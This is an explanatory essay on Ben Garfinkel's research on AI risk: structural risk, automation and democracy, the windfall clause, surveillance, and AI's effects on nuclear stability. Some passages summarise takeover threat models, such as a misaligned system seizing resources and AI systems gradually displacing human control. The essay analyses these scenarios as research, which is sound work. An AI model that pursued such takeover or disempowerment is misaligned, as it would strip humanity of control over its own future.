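# Ben Garfinkel on the political and structural risks of AI

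## Three kinds of lasting harm, and the test Garfinkel applies to them

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the field that studies how progress in artificial intelligence (AI) might cause harm and how present decisions could change the outcome. Since 2018 he has argued that AI could do lasting damage even if no system escapes human control, for instance by weakening democracy or making war between great powers more likely. He took a degree in physics and in mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then studied international relations at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile page, *Ben Garfinkel*. In 2020 he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where his subjects included surveillance and the balance between attack and defence. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within that institute. Garfinkel was GovAI's acting director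 by May 2023, and its *Team* page listed him as executive director in 2026.

Garfinkel separates how likely a harm is from how much anyone can do about it now. In 2023 he called some political harms more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe AI, but said that people concerned with the long term should put unsafe AI first because it is easier to see how to reduce that risk. Throughout, he is interested in effects that last. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he distinguished the temporary upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, such as the migration of workers to the cities, from the changes that remained decades later. He said GovAI tends to work on lasting changes.

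### Accidents, misuse and structure

Part of the vocabulary comes from Garfinkel's colleagues Zwetsloot and Dafoe. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they objected to the habit of sorting every danger from AI into accidents and misuse, and they thanked Garfinkel, among others, for his input. Misuse means that someone uses AI for a bad end, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that AI systems cause catastrophic harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. It includes takeover by misaligned systems, which pursue ends their makers did not want.

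Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to these, meaning the harm that comes from how AI changes incentives, competition and the balance of power. It requires no malfunction and no single culprit. They illustrate it with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they contributed to the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

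In practice, the categories differ in how much one person could change the outcome by acting differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and better deterrence might stop a criminal. When the risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour leaves the danger about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

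Their account of a fatal Uber crash in 2018 shows that the categories overlap. Early commentary blamed the self-driving car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The accident therefore had structural causes, and cases like it complicate any attempt to rank accident risk against structural risk.

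### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel had made his own classification slightly earlier, for a different purpose. He presented it in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many in his audience were longtermists, who held that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in deciding what to work on. He wanted to know whether they had good reasons for their growing interest in AI.

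He began with the argument he thought most people found intuitive. The future matters most ethically, and technology will probably make it very different from the present. AI stands out among the technologies likely to make the largest changes. Therefore, working on AI is a very good way to influence the future.

Garfinkel accepted all three premises but rejected the inference, because a technology can transform the world without offering anyone a useful way to steer it. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel were all transformative, but he found it very hard to imagine what an individual could have done early in the development of any of them that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He thought it "really not clear" that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living today could have done much.

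The missing element is leverage, the chance for people acting now to change the long-run future in a direction they can foresee. Leverage requires contingency, meaning that the outcome could go either way depending on what people do. The result also has to last, and people have to be able to tell in advance which result would be the good one. Garfinkel said that long-term importance may be necessary for leverage but is certainly not sufficient.

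Garfinkel's 2018 example of the Englishman appeals mostly to intuition. He did not go through things the man might have tried and show that each would have failed. He explained why such efforts tend to fail later, in his remarks on farming and competition.

### The three cases

With the general argument out of the way, he turned to three more specific reasons for working on AI.

Garfinkel uses "instability" to mean changes brought by AI that raise the risk of conflict or collapse that does lasting damage. Countries may compete harder as the economic and military rewards of AI grow. One power may overtake another, new weapons may favour attack or make accidental escalation easier, and governments may misread each other while the technology is changing fast. He also listed terrorism and damage to domestic institutions from unemployment or inequality. Most of these are structural risks, but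 terrorism is misuse. He thought many of these concerns were plausible and badly under-researched, but doubted that a mid-sized war would affect the distant future.

Lock-in is a decision or outcome that becomes very hard to reverse and persists for generations. Garfinkel's examples were the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War. A choice about how to design or govern AI, or the result of a strategic contest over it, might last as long or longer. Lock-in meets the requirement of persistence by definition, so the doubts are about whether such moments really occur and whether anyone could know what to lock in. Garfinkel did not expect a truly irreversible decision about AI soon.

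Garfinkel discussed accidents at the greatest length. In 2018, the published case for an accident large enough to derail civilisation rested mainly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the standard story, a single system leaps far ahead of every other system and every human. Its designers then give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve it.

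Garfinkel found the story hard to relate to real engineering. He thought it was unclear why one system should make such a leap. The order of events also seemed backwards to him, since machine learning developers usually supply the goal or the feedback first, and the system then becomes more capable. He didn't see the subtlety of human wishes as an obvious barrier either, because machines had already learned subtle things that nobody could specify exactly, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter. He warned that he was not a technical researcher, and that many people in AI safety held their views for reasons nobody had yet published. He was criticising the written case, which he called less than decisive.

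Garfinkel still did not advise against working on AI. He said that no cause offers high assurance of long-term impact. Work on preventing nuclear war came closest to having a defensible minimum value, because such a war has nearly happened before, could plausibly happen within a century, and he thought it would be difficult to be more than 99 per cent sure that people would eventually recover from it. He could find no such firm minimum for AI, but he thought it was possibly or probably the most promising area, partly because it was so neglected. He estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

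Garfinkel also acknowledged that accidents had first drawn him to the subject, but that by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to instability. He said this might be a case of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in a cause while its reasons keep changing. He thought such drift might reflect good judgement but still considered it a warning sign.

### Why nobody could steer the farming revolution

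Garfinkel's argument relies heavily on the comparison with past revolutions, which he developed at greater length in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023), his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. He argued that AI is starting to become a general purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered way, because many frictions slow them down. AI could go further and become what he calls a revolutionary technology if it ultimately replaces human labour in most domains. He saw only two close parallels in history for a change of that size, the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming.

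Each of the three transitions involves a change in the basis of production. In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel said that farming replaced hunting and gathering, and fossil fuels replaced muscle and other organic sources of energy. With advanced AI, human thought would lose much of its value as labour.

Farming emerged in the Near East between roughly 10,000 and 5000 BC. It yielded far more food from each piece of land and let people stay in one place, so populations grew denser and work more specialised. States and political hierarchies came later. Slavery probably became substantially more common, and people probably became sicker, but interpersonal violence probably fell because states could stop their subjects from killing one another. Garfinkel could not see what someone in 10,000 BC should have done if they had foreseen giant autocratic empires and wanted to prevent them, or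 wanted the benefits of farming without the autocracy.

Garfinkel attributes the spread of farming to competition. He gave his fullest explanation in 2020 in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he took questions online about his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Neolithic world was anarchic in the sense used in international relations, meaning that no authority above the separate communities could enforce agreements between them. Communities had different interests, little power to coerce one another and no reliable way to make binding promises. If a new practice gave its users an edge, some group was almost bound to adopt it eventually. The others then had to copy it or lose influence, and perhaps their independence. So farming spread even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to live as hunter-gatherers.

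Industrialisation worked in a similar way. Garfinkel said in 2023 that several states hesitated to industrialise, which made them easier to colonise or to pressure in other ways. One of his interviewers added that farming had arisen independently about ten times around the world, as one would expect if no particular group's decision mattered very much.

Competition cannot explain everything, because many customs and institutions give no one an advantage. Garfinkel added that norms and institutions tend to change over time even when nothing pushes them in a particular direction, and that they changed more easily before writing existed. A few religious and philosophical traditions have survived for a couple of thousand years in altered form. He knew of no formal political institution, such as a constitution, that had largely stayed in place for more than a few thousand years.

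Together, the two explanations imply that a would-be founder has very little lasting influence. Practices that give a competitive advantage will spread whether or not he wants them to. He may be able to choose among the rest, but those will probably fade or change within a few thousand years. His choice could last only if something suspended the competition or stopped the drift.

This argument explains well why farming won, but it works less well as a general rule about what is worth attempting, because it requires effects to last so long. An institution that lasted three centuries would be very brief compared with the effects of the Neolithic transition, yet it would still shape the lives of about a dozen generations.

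### What could make AI different

Unlike Neolithic farmers, modern states can meet and negotiate, so in 2023 the interviewers for Hear This Idea asked Garfinkel whether better coordination might lead to a different outcome. He was doubtful. Suppose people had somehow agreed to a 5,000-year moratorium on agriculture, he said. If the agreement ever broke down, someone would start planting, and the process would begin again. To prevent a harmful but competitive use of technology, the parties have to hold off more or less forever. Anarchy among states makes that harder because international institutions, in his phrase, have no tanks. He called coordination "a hard push" but didn't rule it out.

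Garfinkel was more hopeful about accident risk, which is a different kind of problem. Practically everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend. If a reliable way of making them safe were also easy to use, nobody would have to give up an advantage to adopt it, so competition would do little to stop it spreading. Researchers might or might not find such methods in time, and a loss of control might be permanent. He could not find this kind of contingency in the earlier revolutions.

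Competition would also stop constraining the outcome if one group won. In the 2020 thread, a commenter named Elliot suggested to Garfinkel that the comparison with farming and industry holds only to the extent that AI progresses slowly. If the first artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, became more powerful than the rest of the world combined, anyone who had influenced its properties would have a huge effect on the future.

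Garfinkel agreed. If progress came suddenly and in one place, a single political community might become much more powerful than the rest, making the world less anarchic. Values and institutions might also be more stable in a society run largely by AI, particularly once no rivals were left. He thought it plausible that humans would eventually have almost no role in running society. If one group had disproportionate influence over the design or use of AI systems at that point, it might have "a ton of influence" over the long-run future. His scenario removes both obstacles that stopped the Neolithic founder, since the dominant group has no serious competitors and AI slows the drift in values and institutions.

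An audience member had raised a vaguer form of the same objection in 2018, asking whether a machine that solves problems differs in kind from a steam engine. Garfinkel replied that people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period. He did not expect that point to come soon, unless things went quite wrong or took a surprising turn, and if the handover took a thousand years, he saw little that people today could do to shape it.

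The disagreement is therefore about how abruptly AI advances and how far the leader pulls ahead. Elliot asked whether a lead of a few months might be enough. Garfinkel answered that the smoother progress is, the harder it is to describe a plausible way for one group to get far ahead, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

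## Automation and the decline of democracy

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argued that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, if people are still around. He thought so partly because democracy has been rare in history, and partly because he worried that automation will remove the economic conditions that helped it spread. He admitted that he had not read very much about democracy and would not be stunned if experts found parts of the essay silly.

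### Five thousand years of autocracy

In what Garfinkel calls a proper democracy, elections decide at least indirectly who holds the most important offices. A large share of the people can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally.

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them have been dictatorships. Little is known about the earliest, Uruk, but the most common theory is that it was a theocracy run by a small priestly class. Monarchy came later and lasted in one form or another for thousands of years. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, but states like these tended to lose their democratic features as they expanded or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a period of major backsliding in the middle.

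Two centuries is a short time for a social trend. Witch-hunting took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had essentially vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel listed Christianity, Islam and the state among the trends that have lasted much longer. From this record alone, he concluded only that strong optimism about democracy would be a mistake.

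Readers of the essay questioned the comparison. One pointed out that Garfinkel had said century-long trends "often" reverse but hadn't counted how many do, and suggested that someone compile a dataset. Garfinkel liked the idea, and said that a dataset covering the late Roman Empire would have to include both the rise of Christianity and the worship of Sol Invictus, which proved much less robust. He added that historians may have missed many short-lived trends in older periods. If so, the surviving record makes trends look more durable than they were, which would support his pessimism.

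Another reader asked why the count should begin with states. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, people lived for most of their history in foraging bands that made decisions together and resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Garfinkel could reply that only states are relevant, but then someone else could narrow the comparison to industrialised states, where democracy has done well. A further commenter cited research suggesting that many prehistoric foragers lived in larger and more unequal groups than Boehm supposed. The objection still weakens Garfinkel's argument, because the choice of comparison largely determines the answer, and justifying that choice requires some explanation of why certain societies become democratic.

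### What industrial elites had to fear

Garfinkel took his account from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They assume that elites naturally resist democracy, because it means giving up power and living with policies that commoners prefer. Elites resist less if they come to fear those policies less or a revolt more, and industrialisation had both effects.

In a farming society, the rich own land, which reformers can easily divide and owners cannot move. Breaking up a car factory is messier and more likely to reduce its output, and the manufacturer can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Incomes also tend to be less unequal in industrial societies, so voters have less reason to demand drastic redistribution. Elites may even gain from moderate redistribution, since tax-funded schools supply them with educated workers.

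Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous. People in cities could more easily form crowds that threatened the government. Mass armies gave commoners weapons and training, and commoners could also resist conscription until they won political concessions. Strikes and unrest did more economic damage because industrial supply chains were long and complex. Rulers might have preferred to calm people by promising better policies while keeping their own powers, but people had little reason to trust those promises. Extending the vote made the promises credible by limiting what rulers could do later.

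Garfinkel worries that full automation would reverse nearly all of this. If machines could suppress protests better than human police, crowds would be much less threatening. Workers would gain nothing by striking if nobody needed their labor, and resisting conscription would put no pressure on a government with an automated army. Schooling the population would no longer make elites richer. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. Voters might then demand radical redistribution more often, since it would disrupt production less and wealth would plainly have little to do with merit.

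The argument requires nearly complete automation. When a reader doubted that AI would displace labour, Garfinkel described an imaginary economy that makes only cheese and bread. People there like cheese sandwiches but won't eat cheese alone, so automating the cheese factories increases the demand for bakers. Once machines make the bread too, a factory owner with ten thousand dollars to spare will buy more machinery instead of hiring anyone. Some people might still pay for human athletes, therapists or priests, but Garfinkel doubted that this would keep most people in work. He thought democracy would be in trouble anyway if machines did the fighting, policing and manufacturing.

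In 2021 this seemed far off. The essay cites a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to match people at every task within about a century and a half, though Garfinkel was unsure about that estimate. Some forecasts are now much shorter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI may beat top experts at virtually all tasks within a few years. This is one group's estimate of what AI will be able to do, and even if it is right, employers and armies would still need time to replace people.

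Garfinkel was optimistic about the short term. In the comments, he gave roughly a 70 per cent chance that the average country would score higher for democracy in 2050 than in 2021. He did not expect automation to damage democracy for a while, unless AI progressed very rapidly.

### How well the theory explains democracy

Garfinkel acknowledged that industrialisation cannot explain why India is a long-standing democracy and China is not. Von Knebel (2026) tests the theory more fully in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review that separates the causes of democracy's rise from the reasons it survives.

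That separation matters because one commenter on Garfinkel's essay objected that an established democracy is fairly resilient, since norms, institutions and the distribution of power adjust to it. On this view, losing the conditions that produced democracy would not be enough to destroy it. Garfinkel thought this might be important, but doubted that such resilience could keep democracy going for centuries after those conditions had gone.

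Von Knebel argues that democracies have also survived because they performed well: they tended to grow richer, win wars and make better use of information. The Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy partly because its central planners could not process enough information. AI could solve that problem, and a government with no concern for privacy might even gain from keeping all its data in one place. Von Knebel thinks the better use of information is the advantage democracies are most likely to lose.

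The two disagree about revolt. Von Knebel thinks it unlikely that elites' fear of their own people was the main cause of modern democracy, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi. The review treats foreign wars as more important, because governments needed willing soldiers and taxpayers and offered them the vote in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars.

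Gun ownership is a poor test of Garfinkel's version, however, because that version depends on crowds, strikes and conscripts. The review also quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The disagreement changes the forecast very little, since automated weapons would reduce the need for citizen soldiers whichever enemy the rulers feared. But von Knebel says that governments may again have to appease their citizens if autonomous weapons become cheap enough for ordinary groups to obtain, though terrorists could obtain them too.

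Von Knebel also points to the Gulf states, which have grown rich but stayed authoritarian. Their wealth comes from oil, which owners cannot move abroad to escape taxes. If data and computing power resemble oil, AI could bring growth without the political effects that growth had elsewhere. Rulers might still provide basic services to keep the public content, and such autocracies could be the most stable of all. Von Knebel concedes that the evidence for any of this is thin, because modern democracy is so young that there are few cases to study.

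### The forecast and its conditions

Garfinkel gave roughly a 4-in-5 chance that the share of people living under a proper democracy in a thousand years would be substantially lower than in 2021, when it was between 10 and 50 per cent depending on the definition. The estimate was conditional on individual people still at least sort of existing, numbering at least a million and largely governing themselves. He told readers not to take the figure too seriously, and later lowered it to 65 per cent, which he called "mostly made-up".

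The lower figure fits his reasoning better. If democracy spread mainly as a cultural fashion, he expected the fashion to pass. If it spread for economic reasons, he thought the best one could suppose was that future changes were as likely to help democracy as to harm it. He did not say how likely each explanation was. If they are equally likely, and the chance of decline is 50 per cent under the economic explanation, the overall chance is at most 75 per cent, even if decline is certain under the cultural one. If decline is 80 per cent likely under the cultural explanation, the overall chance is 65 per cent.

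The forecast applies only if people still govern themselves, which rules out many possible futures. A reader suggested that there might be almost no time between full automation and the end of human control, and Garfinkel agreed that he should have emphasized this more. Another asked whether the forecast covered brain emulations (detailed copies of human minds running on computers). He was torn, because emulations that did no useful work would be in the same weak position as unemployed humans, but it is hard to say what voting means for a mind that can be copied. He felt "a bit silly" reasoning about mechanisms in such a foreign world, and thought the case for starting from even odds was somewhat stronger there.

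One commenter challenged the conclusion that automation leads to dictatorship. The mechanism explains why rulers might stop needing the public, but a fairly large class of machine owners could still share power among themselves. This seems right, and it fits the wording of the forecast, which covers the decline of democracy but not what would replace it.

Garfinkel was predicting a worse future, though not necessarily a terrible one. He wrote that most people already lived under dictatorial governments, and that the average person in Hanoi did not feel they were living through a catastrophe. The reader he was answering thought that if life everywhere were like life in Hanoi forever, that might still be a catastrophe if it meant giving up a far better future.

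### When the elites lose control as well

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop the assumption that people remain in charge. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because those systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

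Kulveit and colleagues apply Garfinkel's argument to a wider range of institutions and also count elites among the losers. They argue that managers and officials who insist on making decisions themselves will fall behind rivals who leave decisions to AI, much as communities that refused to farm fell behind those that did. Losing control in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in another, since companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

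Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs a stronger assumption than Garfinkel's does, because an owner who delegates decisions to a machine still has power if he can overrule or replace it. They reply that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise. If they are wrong about that, a small group of owners could stay in control, which is closer to the future Garfinkel feared in 2021. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Garfinkel's forecast could still hold after long interruptions because it covers a thousand years.

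### Could an automated regime last?

Dictatorships have fallen before, so a decline in democracy would not have to be permanent. It would become permanent only if something stopped the usual turnover of regimes, and automation might do so. A dictator depends on human soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or change sides. Machines that reliably obeyed him would remove that danger.

In 2018, Garfinkel doubted that irreversible decisions about AI were near. His 2020 suggestion that values and institutions could become more stable once software carried them out is consistent with that doubt, because it was about what could happen later, after machines had taken over much of the work of government.

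In 2021 Garfinkel pointed out that automation could protect either a democracy or a dictatorship. Machines that enforced the law and counted votes correctly might make democratic institutions much harder to tamper with, and similar machines could preserve a dictatorship. Much would therefore depend on who held power when machines took over these jobs. He expected democracies to take more people's values into account in decisions with lasting consequences, and the average dictator to have worse values than the average person. He also thought that elites in a much richer society might have less to fear from sharing their wealth, because they would still be enormously rich with half as much. He was unsure what, if anything, people today should do about these possibilities.

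### Sharing an AI windfall

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause*, a report Garfinkel co-authored, that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They feared that a few firms might capture most of the gains from AI, and that their shareholders could then hold disproportionate influence over society for a long time. The forum post *FHI Report* links the proposal directly to lock-in, giving the example of a transformative AI system programmed mainly to benefit the shareholders of the company that built it.

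The amount a firm owes depends on its annual profit as a share of world economic output. The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its range. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion, with both figures in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | What the firm owes |
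|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, because profits do not reach this level |

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under a tenth of the firm's profit. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The paper found no firm in history that would have reached the 20 per cent bracket, and it described the brackets as an illustration, not a definite proposal.

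A commenter on *FHI Report* objected that the clause would discourage investment, because an investment with a 20 per cent return would yield only 5 per cent after corporate tax of about 25 per cent and a windfall payment of 50 per cent. The poster accepted that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat but thought the benefits probably outweighed this. The commenter's example uses the 50 per cent windfall rate, which applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the clause's 20 per cent rate, the return would be 11 per cent.

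The clause has a more serious weakness if Garfinkel is right about democracy. Firms would sign partly to please employees, customers and governments, but full automation would give them much less reason to please employees. They would have to commit while they still needed those people, and courts would have to remain strong enough to enforce the promise later. Even then, the public would receive money without regaining the bargaining power that work used to give it.

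### A more hopeful view of surveillance

Cheap surveillance would help a government that no longer needed its citizens' consent. Garfinkel nevertheless argued that there was room for optimism in a talk on the history of privacy, published in 2020. He distinguished social privacy, which people lose when neighbours or relatives find things out, from institutional privacy, which they lose to governments and companies. Before industrialisation, families commonly slept in one room and people knew each other's business. Institutions knew much less, and a medieval king could hardly find out how many subjects he had. Technology has since improved social privacy and badly eroded institutional privacy. Garfinkel guessed that most people had gained overall, but he excepted those who had lived under East Germany's secret police and Uighurs under surveillance in China.

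He expected AI to make institutional privacy worse in the near term. The East German Stasi relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants, and he asked readers to imagine a government doing the same work for a hundredth of the cost. He hoped that in the longer term institutions could learn the one fact they need without collecting other information, as a sniffer dog can find a bomb without anyone searching the bag.

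Secure multiparty computation does something similar with data. Several parties process scrambled information together, and none of them can read it as long as at least one follows the rules. Estonian researchers used it to study whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate. They analyzed education and tax records together without seeing either set or merging them. In principle the technique works for any computation, including training an AI system. But in 2020 it was far too slow and awkward for most uses, and Garfinkel did not expect it to be used everywhere within a decade.

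He mainly addressed cases in which an institution has a good reason to want the information, such as catching a bank robber. A government that wants to watch its opponents has no reason to adopt the technique. It could also control every party to the computation, so nobody could keep the data secret from it.

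## War and instability between states

Garfinkel's other main political worry is that AI could make war between great powers more likely. In a 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, he revisited the routes to war from his 2018 talk, with more doubts, and added two more specific dangers. Better tracking might expose nuclear weapons that are safe only while they stay hidden, and autonomous weapons might make fighting escalate faster.

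### The fear of being overtaken

If governments come to believe that national power depends on AI, a country in the lead may accept a dangerous confrontation now to avoid a weaker position later. Garfinkel's example in 2023 was the United States worrying about China. He mentioned *Destined for War*, a book that argues conflict becomes more likely when a rising state threatens to surpass the leading one. He said this view was fairly common among scholars of international relations, but that nobody had straightforward evidence for it. Testing it would require knowing whether a particular war would still have broken out if the weaker side had not been catching up.

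Garfinkel thought it possible that American limits on China's access to advanced chips had already raised the risk of war slightly. The limits increase tension between the two countries. They may also remove one of China's reasons for leaving Taiwan alone, since a country that cannot buy advanced chips has less to lose if an invasion cuts off the supply. He did not weigh this risk against the possibility that the limits slow China's military use of AI.

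Recent nuclear diplomacy offers some support for the general idea. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American concern about China's nuclear build-up was one of the main obstacles to extending New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. A leading power that sees a rival catching up has less reason to accept limits on its own forces. But the United States was reacting to warheads and missiles, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a race in AI would have the same effect.

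### Hidden weapons and second strikes

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to devastate the attacker in return. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by firing first. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, which are very hard to find, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. If AI could locate all of these at once, an enemy might be tempted to destroy them. Their owner, fearing this, might fire early in a crisis.

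Garfinkel mentioned this danger in 2023 but also said that military technology can prevent wars. Most people think that nuclear weapons on both sides made the Cold War less likely to turn into open fighting. He found this quite plausible, though hard to prove, and thought other historical cases were more ambiguous.

In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez discussed this danger with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy thought AI was unlikely to make a disarming strike possible if it advances gradually. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at the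 same moment, because one that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads.

Trucks are easier to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI could use them to greatly narrow the search. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting hung over roads, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the real targets. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubted that a president would risk the country by relying on a computer to have found every target.

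How much certainty an attacker needs is disputed. Most academics who study deterrence think destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view could find an imperfect tracking system useful, and its rivals would have reason to fear it.

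The reassuring conclusion also depends on rivals having time to respond. If AI advanced faster than they could adapt, Winter-Levy said, one side could be dangerously exposed for periods. Rivals could see new sensors across the ocean, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how a country analyses data it already collects, and so would not know they needed to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. Even then, Winter-Levy expected testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow any attempt to use the advantage.

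So this danger looks less likely than it first sounds, unless AI progress is very fast. But countries that fear for their weapons may respond by building more warheads, driving their launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch. Each of these countermeasures makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident.

### Escalation at machine speed

In 2023, Garfinkel retold a story from the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain how fear can cause a war that neither side wants. An armed burglar meets an armed homeowner. Each thinks the other may be about to shoot, which makes each more inclined to shoot first. If thirty seconds pass and nobody fires, both have less reason to be afraid. On this account, fast weapons are dangerous because they may not leave enough time for that fear to ease.

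Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI could create instability between nuclear powers. If AI speeds up ordinary warfare, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make decisions. They might then plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or give local commanders permission to fire. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. An AI system for the same job would have to train on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and the officer on duty might trust it too much to overrule it.

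Horowitz also gives the opposite case. Militaries want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them, and software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, also speed up war, but he considers AI distinctive because people may also hand their judgement to it.

Garfinkel thinks the outcome will depend mainly on how confident countries are in their second-strike forces. Those that feel secure have little reason to risk using unreliable software, whereas North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. If he is right, AI could make war more likely even if it never finds a submarine, because a country only needs to fear that its weapons are vulnerable. But he stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this.

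Since Garfinkel's interview, governments have moved closer to the conditions that make this route dangerous. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. Governments increasingly agree that a human must authorise any launch, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control in November 2024. Kimball objects that governments have not agreed on what this requires in practice. An officer with two minutes to choose from a software-generated list of options is still formally in control. Kimball writes for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. His evidence concerns how widely militaries are adopting AI and does not show that AI has made any crisis worse.

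### When growth favours attack, and when it favours defence

Garfinkel's most technical work on war, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), examines what happens to the balance between attack and defence when both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the balance can shift, though earlier scholars often expressed it as a fixed ratio. Under a fixed ratio, if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is not much use, because the attacker can go round it, and doubling the spending closes the gap. They suggest that France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason the French fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border.

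Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describe a conflict with a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. Investment can mean money, troops or effort. They measure the offense-defense balance in two ways. The first is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of the two investments. The second is how much the attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a fixed level of success. The balance scales when these measures change as D grows.

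Their clearest example is the search for zero days, flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds A flaws, up to a maximum of N. The chance that the defender has missed any one of them is (N − D)/N, which falls to zero once D reaches N. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero days the attacker can expect:

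F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

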